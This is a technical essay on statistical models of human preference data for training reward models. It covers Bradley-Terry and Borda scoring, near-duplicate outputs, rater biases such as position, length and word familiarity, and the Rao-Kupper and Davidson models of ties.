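The Bradley-Terry model can't represent the second case, because two outputs with equal scores must do equally well against any third output. Suppose that raters split evenly between A and B, but prefer A+, an improved version of A, to A 90% of the time and to B only 55% of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that they prefer A+ to A 78% of the time, A+ to B 67% of the time, and B to A 62% of the time instead of 50%. The model scores A below B because A lost to A+ much more often than B did.

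Two of the other states can produce a similar pattern, and one of them is an unnoticed difference. Suppose the smallest noticeable difference is 1, A scores 0, B scores 0.5 and A+ scores 1.2. The rater notices that A+ is better than A but not that it is better than B. A second improvement, A++, can test this explanation. If A+ is noticeably better than A, and A++ than A+, then A++ is more than 2 points above A. B can be at most 1 point above A, so A++ must be noticeably better than B. If the rater still has no preference between A++ and B, a fixed threshold can't explain her choices.

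An even split can also come from disagreement between raters. Suppose an improvement adds 0.5 to A's score. If the raters were indifferent, A's win rate against B rises from 50% to 62%. If half the raters favored A by 4 points and half favored B by 4 points, it rises only to 51%, because their choices were already nearly certain. A researcher who sees only the pooled win rate could mistake this disagreement for indifference.

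### Which data separate the four states

Developers can tell an even split from an agreed preference by having several raters label the same pair, but they need to collect other information to find out why the raters split.

| Why raters split evenly | With a tie button | Same rater judges the pair twice | After a small, noticeable improvement to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are indifferent | Mostly ties | Same choice about half the time | A wins more often |
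| Half strongly prefer each | Few ties | Same choice nearly every time | Almost no change |
| Difference too small to notice | Mostly ties | Same choice about half the time | A often wins; it wins after two such improvements |
| Merits hard to weigh | Depends on how the rater understands "tie" | Could go either way | A may still not win |

The entries for repeated judgements assume that raters without a preference choose at random each time. In the numerical example above, a rater with a 4-point preference would make the same choice twice 96% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent one. But a rater may remember her first answer or have a habit, such as choosing whichever reply comes first, so consistency alone doesn't prove that she has a preference.

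No single column separates all four states. Ties and repeated judgements identify the raters who strongly disagree, and small improvements help distinguish indifference from merits that are hard to weigh. To separate indifference from an unnoticed difference, researchers need to make the difference larger, as with the ten swaps.

In ordinary preference datasets, usually at most one person labels each comparison, according to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). With one label per pair, developers can't see whether raters split, let alone what a split means.

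### The Borda count

When raters disagree, the Bradley-Terry model has to combine their preferences somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of an output is its average chance of winning against the outputs in the set:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs and $P(a \succ b)$ is the preference rate across all raters. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each output any score.

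This follows from the property shown in the roast pork example, that each item's expected number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number. If A has a higher score than B, A also has more expected wins overall, because the logistic function always rises. So A must actually have won more often overall. The theorem includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite without changing their order.

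Two outputs with equal scores have equal average win rates, but raters may still favor one over the other when comparing them directly. Xiao and colleagues use a classic example from voting theory, in which a third of the raters rank three outputs A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters therefore prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each output wins half its comparisons overall, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair, despite the two-to-one majorities.

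The Borda count is sometimes a reasonable summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs in the same order as their average value if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every output and are independent between outputs, under a mild condition on that distribution. Random mistakes may meet these conditions, but deviations on a reply about the Pell Grant do not, because that reply divides raters much more than most others.

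### Near-copies of one output can change the scores of others

An output's average win rate depends on which outputs it is compared with. If a dataset contains several versions of the same reply, that reply has more influence on the other outputs' averages. Procaccia and colleagues call such versions approximate clones, and their examples include a reply with an adjective replaced by a synonym.

Their proof uses three outputs and three groups of raters. To give the outputs some content, let A recommend mud baths as the elephant's way to keep cool, let B recommend shade, and let C be the reply about big ears. The groups have these strengths in the original form of the model:

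| Output | 40% of raters | 30% of raters | 30% of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mud) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| B (shade) | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| C (ears) | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across all the raters, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A has the highest average win rate, and its best-fitting score is about 0.12 above B's.

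Now suppose the developers add a copy of C that says "large ears" instead of "big ears". Every rater is indifferent between the two versions, and the model correctly gives them equal scores. But A and B are now each compared with two replies about ears instead of one. B usually beats them and A usually loses to them, so B's average rises above A's. B's best-fitting score is now about 0.10 above A's, even though no rater has changed her mind and 64% still prefer A to B.

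This can't happen if all the raters share one set of Bradley-Terry scores. Those scores would reproduce every preference rate exactly, and extra comparisons with C wouldn't change them. When raters disagree, there may be no scores that reproduce all the rates, and the fit has to be a compromise. Adding a copy gives some of the rates more weight, which changes the compromise. A model can therefore give two synonyms equal scores and still rank two other outputs differently than it would if only one of the synonyms were in the data.

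Procaccia and colleagues also tested this with neural networks. They used GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward function trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. They constructed this example, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

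The researchers correct for this by giving similar outputs less weight. An output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. A near-copy therefore gets most of its weight from the output it resembles. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average scores of the three topics roughly the same when the researchers added the copies.

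The method assumes that raters value nearby texts similarly. This is reasonable for "big" and "large", but not for two coding solutions that differ only by a fatal mistake in one of them. Exact duplicates are easier to handle because developers can merge their data.

### Can a reward model recognize a split pair?

A Bradley-Terry reward model ought to give similar scores to two outputs that split raters evenly, because this minimises its loss on the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether this happens, using two datasets that kept individual raters' judgements. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and could call it a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each output a score from 1 to 5.

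Raters disagreed about which output was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one output and others the other. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements and found that length played a part in about four in ten. Other causes included unclear prompts, formatting and taste, while errors in the outputs were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Most of these splits therefore came from real differences of opinion, and few likely came from raters choosing at random between equivalent texts.

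The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. For each pair, they recorded the probability the model gave that its higher-scoring output would be preferred. For models trained on majority votes, this probability averaged 79% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 66% on pairs that most raters called tied. Training on every rater's label separately lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. The averages can't fall below 50%, because they always refer to the higher-scoring output, so even small random errors in the scores push them up. Under both training methods, the average was still closer to 50% for ties than for agreed preferences.

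The models did much worse on split pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score difference could identify these pairs, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair of the other kind. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
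| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

If split pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full data, the standard error of these values is about 0.04 or more, so the Bradley-Terry results are compatible with guessing. This may be because the outputs in a split pair often differ in some obvious way, such as length. If most raters in the training data prefer longer replies, a reward model will score the longer one clearly higher, even on prompts where many people want a short answer.

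The last two models in the table give each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number, an approach that Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed earlier. In its simplest version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output, and the preference rate is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large standard deviation is meant to show that raters disagree about the output. But if the two means are equal, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are. An even split on one pair therefore says nothing about whether the raters were indifferent or divided, and the model has to infer this from comparisons with other outputs.

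Zhang and colleagues' model treats a gap of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. It also lets the scores of two similar outputs vary together. An earlier version, which ignored ties and strength of preference and treated the scores as independent, reached only 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. It was also much less accurate at predicting which output raters preferred, while the newer model was as accurate as Bradley-Terry. The two versions differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels for ties and strength of preference. Even the best value, 0.648, is too low to identify individual split pairs reliably.

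Later work gives a reason to keep majority votes anyway. Xiao and colleagues show that if each pair has a single label, the majority's choice, the reward model ranks outputs by how many others they beat. An output that a majority prefers to each alternative then always comes first, which the Borda count doesn't guarantee. However, the labels don't distinguish a vote of 51 to 49 from a vote of 100 to 0.

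A majority vote cannot settle an exact tie. Xiao and colleagues leave ties out of their analysis and say that developers can resolve them arbitrarily. Suppose raters split evenly between "big" and "large", and a majority prefers each to a third reply. If the developers award the tie to "large", it beats both other replies. Without a penalty on extreme scores, the best-fitting score difference between the two synonyms is then infinite.

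## How raters choose when two outputs are equivalent

A rater with no preference between "big" and "large" still has to pick one, and she may do it by habit. Preference testing often assumes that indifferent raters pick at random, in which case their clicks cancel out and the two scores converge. ASTM's *E2263*, an industry standard for paired preference tests, requires assessors in a forced choice to name a sample even if they select it at random, and a theorem about preference models with ties also relies on random choices.

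Suppose a habit leads 55% of indifferent raters to pick "large" over "big". The Bradley-Terry model then scores "large" 0.20 higher, as it would if the raters preferred the word. This false difference is one standard error from zero with 100 labels and ten with 10,000, so collecting more labels makes it look more like a real preference without reducing it.

The harm a rater's habit does depends on what triggers it. A habit of choosing whatever is on the right favours neither output if each appears there half the time, but a habit of choosing the longer output or the more familiar word favours the same text wherever it appears.

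### Choosing between identical items

When the items are identical, only their position or label can sway the choice. In the 1970s, psychologists pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

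The position people favour depends on the setting. In *Choices from Identical Options*, shoppers facing four rows of the same supermarket product took 71% of their purchases from the middle two. People choosing between equally long routes instead avoided the middle ones and favoured the last. Developers therefore can't measure a position habit in one setting and subtract it in every other.

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food, have given tasters two identical samples, called a placebo pair, and let them answer "no preference." Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 consumers this way, mostly with potato chips. When the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of consumers chose it, wherever it appeared on the form. When the form had two or three such options, the share rose to as much as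 60%. Choosing at random would give similar figures, 33% for one option in three and 60% for three in five.

Random ticking can't be the whole explanation, because the share of "no preference" answers also varies between groups. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, served grapefruit juice to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The Americans chose "no preference" between identical samples 24% of the time, and the Japanese 9%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical chips, juices or cookies. Having consumers rate how much they liked each sample, instead of choosing between them, reduced these false preferences only slightly.

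Some tasters may have noticed a real difference, since two chips from the same bag are never perfectly identical, but the wording of the task seems to matter more. Researchers sometimes use a placebo pair to screen out people who state false preferences. Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014) report in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* that this usually leaves only 20–35% of the sample. When they changed the instructions and questions so that the test no longer nudged people towards a preference, 80–90% remained. Most of the consumers could evidently report having no preference, but the usual test led them to pick a favourite.

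False preferences of this kind don't necessarily distort Bradley-Terry scores. If 70% of tasters name a winner between identical chips and split evenly, the fitted score difference is still zero. But false preferences do make the tie button less useful for detecting indifference. If raters of text behave like tasters of chips, most raters with no preference between "big" and "large" will name a winner even when they can choose a tie.

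A partial remedy is to measure how people respond to equivalent items and use the result as a baseline. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, discuss a baseline that sensory scientists call an identicality norm, the share of people who state a preference between identical samples of a type of product. Suppose 76% state a preference between identical juices and 95% between two different juices, with an even split in both cases. The extra preferences suggest that the different juices divide people into opposing groups. Christensen and colleagues warn that one proposed test detects such differences too often unless the norm comes from a very large sample. Developers could set a norm for text by mixing pairs of close paraphrases into the raters' work. Exact copies would be a poor choice because raters can see at once that they are the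 same.

### Position cancels out if the order is random

Let $b$ be the amount that a position habit adds to the log-odds of choosing the output on the right. If A appears on the right half the time, raters choose it at the rate

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta + b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta - b).$$

When $\Delta = 0$, this is 0.5 for any $b$, so the habit creates no false difference between equivalent outputs, but it makes real differences look smaller. A four-to-one habit, as strong as the one in the stockings experiment, means $b = 1.39$. An output that is 1 point better then wins 66% of comparisons instead of 73%, and the fitted score difference is 0.66. If the order is not random, for example because developers always show the newer model's output on the right, the fitted score difference shifts in that output's favor by up to 1.39 points.

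Researchers can detect a rater's habit of choosing by position by showing her the same pair twice with the order swapped. If she always picks the right-hand output, she will choose a different output each time. *Duo-trio difference-preference test with two replications* used similar reversals in a study where 208 consumers tasted fermented milk. The tasters had a reference sample and tended to prefer whichever of two other samples they thought matched it. The researchers counted a preference that changed with the reference as no preference, which removed the bias.

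The evidence that human raters of text habitually favour one position is weak. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of replies and found no bias towards the first or the second (p = 0.593). Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear position bias with juice either, although they suspected that their procedure had helped to prevent it. Neither result rules out a habit that appears only when outputs are equally good. If a fifth of all pairs are near-ties and raters choose the first output in 60% of those, its overall share rises only from 50% to 52%. Detecting that rise at two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons.

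In the same reading data, raters who went back and forth between the two replies at least twice were more likely to disagree with others about which was better, so this switching may be a sign of indecision. Developers who log reading behaviour could use it to find pairs on which a click carries little information, without asking the rater anything.

Language models that act as raters show a clearer position bias. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that a model's probability of preferring A to B and its probability of preferring B to A often don't add up to 1, because both depend on the order of presentation. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to whichever of two equivalent outputs comes first. The two probabilities then add up to 1.4, and a Bradley-Terry fit to only one order would score the first output 0.85 higher. Averaging over both orders, as the paper does before fitting, brings the preference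 back to 0.5.

### Length stays with the text

Swapping the order of two outputs doesn't correct for a habit of choosing the longer one, because the swap doesn't change their lengths. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model judges favoured longer answers, their own writing and the first option. Its researchers balanced the order of the options, stopped each judge from rating its own model's answers and repeated every prompt five times. Repetition reduces random noise but doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for long answers.

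Human raters often favour longer texts too, but it is harder to say when this is a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which asked people to judge legal writing, points out that a good legal answer may have to be long to cover edge cases. To separate length from quality, the study rewrote the lower-quality output in 300 comparisons so that the longer output became the shorter one. Returning raters then judged the new pairs. In this design, raters will switch sides if they follow length but not if they follow quality.

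A similar test for outputs of equal quality would compare a reply about elephants with the same reply plus a sentence that tells the reader nothing new. If raters choose the padded version more often in either position, they are using length as a tie-breaker. The Bradley-Terry model would correctly predict their choices and give the empty sentence a positive value.

### Familiar text and the typicality bias

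A rater may also lean towards text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with older findings in psychology, such as the tendency to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easily read statements as truer. They measured familiarity by how probable a language model finds the text before any preference training. Their formula for the score is

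$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight on familiarity. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. If $\alpha$ is zero, familiarity has no effect on the score. If it is positive, raters choose the more familiar of two equally useful outputs more than half the time, and training on their choices makes the language model favour text that was already likely.

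To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated single replies for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each reply they computed $\bar\ell$, the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), with two models that had not yet had preference training. They then fitted

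$$P(i \text{ rated more helpful than } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\bar\ell_i - \bar\ell_j)\big).$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which familiarity accounts for the whole score difference. As a check, they added the difference in correctness as a second term and fitted the model to 28,283 pairs that could differ in correctness.

| Model used to measure familiarity | Pairs | Estimated α | 95% interval |
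|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Base | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| GLM 4.5 Base | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Base | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| GLM 4.5 Base | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.58 |

The intervals follow from the reported standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05. On the matched pairs, the difference in familiarity had a large and clearly nonzero effect. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the chance of the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

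It is less clear that the effect is a bias. Two replies with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, which can all affect helpfulness. A garbled reply is less helpful and less probable, so $\alpha$ would be positive even if raters cared only about quality. The ratings also have only a few levels, so replies with equal ratings can still differ in correctness. Length may also contribute. Later words are often easier to predict, so longer replies can have a higher average log-probability, and the formula has no term for length.

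The regression can't show how raters break ties, because no rater had to choose between two replies they considered equally good. The outcome variable records which reply had the higher helpfulness rating, so the regression can only use pairs whose ratings differ.

A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same difficulty. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often a model without preference training gave the winning text the higher probability. Across five models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. But winners are usually better texts, and GPT-4 rather than human raters labeled one of the four datasets.

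The estimate also needs care when applied to synonyms, because the score formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the researchers' regression uses the average per token. Suppose a language model finds "big" three times as likely as "large" in "They flap their big ears", and the two versions are otherwise equally likely. The log-probabilities of the whole texts then differ by 1.10. If a rater weighted that difference by 0.57, she would pick "big" 65% of the time. With the average per token, she would pick it 52.6% of the time in this sentence of about six tokens and 50.2% of the time in a reply of 100 tokens, so the measured effect predicts only a faint preference between synonyms, and almost none in a long reply.

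### Experiments with "delve" and "nuanced"

A more direct test is to hold the content fixed and change the words. In Tom Juzek and Zina Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), 201 people in India chose between versions of scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. One version had at least three words from a list of 21 that chatbots use far more often than people do, and the other had none. In half of the pairs, the version with the overused words had "delve" in its opening sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, which could not be distinguished from chance.

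Juzek and Ward suspected that their method had made some texts worse, since a word like "surpasses" is out of place in an abstract that doesn't describe one thing exceeding another. They also included control pairs in which neither version had the overused words, and took the 50.0% to 50.0% split on these pairs as a sign that the method worked. However, they had numbered the two versions of each control pair at random, so the average would be close to 50% even if raters had a clear favourite in every pair.

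Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They first looked for words that preference training might have promoted. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before instruction and preference training and one from after, continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, up from 0.6 in the earlier one. The later version then wrote 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed any variant with "delve" or another notorious word, and kept 30 pairs of similar length in which one variant had many of the candidate words and the other had few.

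They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person saw up to 20 of the pairs, with the sides randomised. After strict checks on attention and reading speed, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the variant with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.10.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each rater and each pair contributed many of them. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and pairs, and also gives 52.4%, with a test statistic of 33. But that statistic compares 52.4% with zero, and indifferent raters would choose the variant 50% of the time. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs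 from 49% to 55%, which includes 50%.

The average also hides differences between words. Participants chose the variant with more promoted words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and say it needs more data. It would fit the earlier result for "delve" if people turn against a word once they associate it with chatbots.

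The effect of a single synonym must be much smaller than 0.10, because the two variants in each pair differed in many words and came from the extremes of 500 attempts. If ten words contributed equally, each would add 0.01 to the score. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take about 160,000 labels comparing two texts that differ in one such word. A reward model could still learn the difference, because it can pool labels from many texts that contain the word.

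### Is a slight liking for the familiar word a real preference?

One can object that raters' preference for familiar words needs no correction, because familiar words make text easier to read, which is a benefit. Nobody has an independent standard for the right word, so if 52.4% of people choose one version, the reward model should learn exactly that. On this view, a rater who leans towards "large" is not fully indifferent, and the Bradley-Terry model represents her correctly with a small score difference.

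The objection is convincing for a taste that the rater would have as a reader, but not for a preference based on position, which has nothing to do with the text. A preference for certain words could be either a taste or a shortcut. Juzek and Ward suggest that a rater who skims an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of good content. In that case she is using the words as evidence of the content's quality, and when two texts have the same content, she wrongly concludes that one is better. Her clicks would be the same if she simply liked the words.

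Asking raters for their reasons is unlikely to show how they chose. The stockings shoppers denied that position had influenced them, and people can defend choices they never made. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

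Repeating the comparison is of limited help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters judge 75 pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, about the rate expected if raters had an 80% chance of choosing a particular reply each time. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their reward models only on the "much better" ones. However, a slight preference can be real even when a rater's choices are inconsistent. A rater with a true score difference of 0.10 would make the same choice twice only 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

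Changing the conditions of the choice is more informative. Researchers could tell half the raters that two abstracts report the same findings equally accurately, and tell the other half nothing. If the lean towards the promoted words disappears in the first group, raters were using the words as a clue to the content, and the reward model should not learn to treat them as quality. If it remains, the raters like the words themselves. Giving raters more time, or texts from their own field, would test the same explanation, because both reduce the need for shortcuts. For food, the jump from 20–35% to 80–90% after a change of instructions suggests that the test produces much of the preference, but an experiment is needed to establish whether the same is true of words.

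Raters can have a real preference that the chatbot's users don't share. Raters are often younger than the general public, and many live in countries other than those where complaints about "delve" began. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the raters may be ahead of a change in the language. Comparing raters with the people who will use the chatbot would show whether they share the preference.

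Single comparisons also don't measure the effect of repetition. A reader may slightly prefer "large ears" in one reply but tire of "large" after seeing it in every reply for a month. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two sets of twenty replies, one that always uses "large" and one that alternates it with a synonym. If readers choose "large" in single replies but prefer the mixed set, they do like the word, but a chatbot that always uses it would please them less than one that varies its wording.

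## Preference models that give ties their own probability

On a form with a tie button, a rater who compares the "big" and "large" replies can answer that neither is better, but the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer no probability. Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 each added a tie as a third outcome, with a parameter ν that sets how often equally good items tie. They had different ideas of what a tie is, and their models give different probabilities whenever the two scores differ.

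### Rao and Kupper's threshold

In Bradley's account, the rater takes a noisy reading of the score difference, $\Delta + \varepsilon$, and prefers A whenever the reading is above zero, however slightly. Rao and Kupper thought this asked too much of some judges, whose senses are not sharp enough to pick up a small difference, as Chen and colleagues explain. They added a threshold η. The rater prefers A if the reading is above η, prefers B if it is below −η, and declares a tie if it falls in between. Because ε has the logistic distribution, the chance of each preference is a shifted Bradley-Terry curve:

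$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \eta), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \eta)$$

The tie gets the remaining probability. Writing $\nu = e^{\eta}$ and using strengths in place of scores gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \nu\, p_B}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\, p_A\, p_B}{(p_A + \nu\, p_B)(\nu\, p_A + p_B)}$$

A's probability of an outright win is therefore its Bradley-Terry probability of beating an opponent ν times as strong as B. If the threshold is zero, then ν is 1, ties have probability zero, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two items of equal strength tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, which is one half at ν = 3.

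Without the noise, the rule reduces to Luce's semiorder, in which the coffee drinker notices only differences above a fixed size. TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for matching players on Xbox Live, uses a similar threshold with normally distributed noise.

### Davidson's ratio of wins

Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is $p_A/p_B$. Luce had made this ratio part of his "choice axiom", a proposed law for choices among any number of items. Rao and Kupper's model does not preserve the ratio, because its threshold changes how wins relate to strengths. At Δ = 2, A is 7.4 times as strong as B, but with ν = 3 it wins 16.5 times as often as it loses.

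Davidson wanted to keep the ratio. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that ties become rarer as the contest becomes more one-sided. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the two requirements are

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\nu \sqrt{P(A \succ B)\, P(B \succ A)}$$

By the ratio requirement, the two win probabilities are $k\,p_A$ and $k\,p_B$ for some number $k$, so the tie probability is $2\nu k \sqrt{p_A p_B}$. All three must add up to 1, which fixes $k$:

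$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}$$

Here ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model, and equally strong items tie with probability $\nu/(1 + \nu)$. Other papers leave out the factor 2 or use another letter, so the tie parameter can look different for the same data.

At ν = 1 the denominator is a perfect square and the win probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/2)^2$. Two independent Bradley-Terry raters who each perceive half the score difference would give the same probabilities. If they agree, the output they chose wins, and if they disagree, the result is a tie.

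*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists further properties of Davidson's model. If the ties are set aside, the remaining wins follow Bradley-Terry exactly, whatever the value of ν. At the best fit, each item's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal its observed wins plus half its observed ties. In a tournament where every pair meets equally often, the model therefore ranks the items as a league table would, with 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie. This supports the workaround of counting a tie as half a win, at least if only the order matters.

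### A worked comparison

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good outputs tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao and Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. The models then predict the following rates for the higher-scored output:

| Score difference Δ | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
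| 6 | 99% / 0.7% / 0.1% | 91% / 9% / 0.2% |

Part of the gap at Δ = 2 arises because the same score difference gives a higher ratio of wins to losses in Rao and Kupper's model. But even if Davidson's score difference is raised to 2.80, so that A wins 16.5 times as often as it loses in both models, his model predicts 32% ties against Rao and Kupper's 25%. Enough comparisons could therefore show which model describes a group of raters better. As the bottom row shows, a tie on a pair with an obvious winner is nearly impossible under Rao and Kupper's model, so a single "tie" from a careless rater will distort the fit more than it would under Davidson's.

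The models also differ in what happens when developers discard the ties and fit Bradley-Terry to the remaining comparisons. If the raters follow Davidson's model, the developers lose data but still recover the right score differences. If the raters follow Rao and Kupper's with ν = 3, the developers estimate a true difference of 1 as 1.47, because the remaining comparisons are mostly those in which the rater saw a clear difference.

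### Forcing a choice when raters would have tied

Most preference datasets come from forms without a tie button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data if the raters' judgements follow Rao and Kupper's model. They imagine that raters first choose between A, B and "tie", and that those who choose "tie" must then pick an output. Their key assumption is that this second pick is random, so half of the ties go to each output.

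Let $W$ be the probability that A wins outright and $L$ the probability that it loses. The share of raters who end up choosing A is $W$ plus half the ties. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + W - L)$$

With unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry fits the log-odds of that share, so

$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1 - q} = \log\frac{1 + W - L}{1 - W + L}$$

Under Rao and Kupper's model, $W = e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta} + \nu)$ and $L = 1/(1 + \nu e^{\Delta})$. Putting them over a common denominator gives

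$$W - L = \frac{\nu\,(e^{2\Delta} - 1)}{\nu e^{2\Delta} + (1 + \nu^2)\,e^{\Delta} + \nu}$$

Adding this to 1 cancels the last term of the denominator, and subtracting it from 1 cancels the first. What is left, with $c = (1 + \nu^2)/(2\nu)$, is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{e^{\Delta} + c}{c\,e^{\Delta} + 1}$$

The logarithm is the error in the fitted difference. At Δ = 0 the fraction is 1, so the error is zero and equal outputs keep equal scores. For a positive Δ, the bottom of the fraction exceeds the top by $(c - 1)(e^{\Delta} - 1)$. This is positive, because $c - 1 = (\nu - 1)^2/(2\nu)$ is positive whenever ν is above 1. The fitted difference is then too small. As Δ grows, the fraction falls towards $1/c$ without reaching it, so the shortfall is always less than

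$$\log\frac{1 + \nu^2}{2\nu}$$

Negative differences behave the same way with A and B exchanged. The order of the two outputs never flips, since A wins more often than it loses whenever its score is higher. (Liu, Ge and Zhu write the tie parameter as θ. Their introduction also gives the Bradley-Terry probability as $\sigma(-\Delta r)$ where it should be $\sigma(\Delta r)$, but the theorem doesn't depend on this slip.)

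With ν = 3 the shortfall stays below 0.51:

| True difference | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 4.50 |

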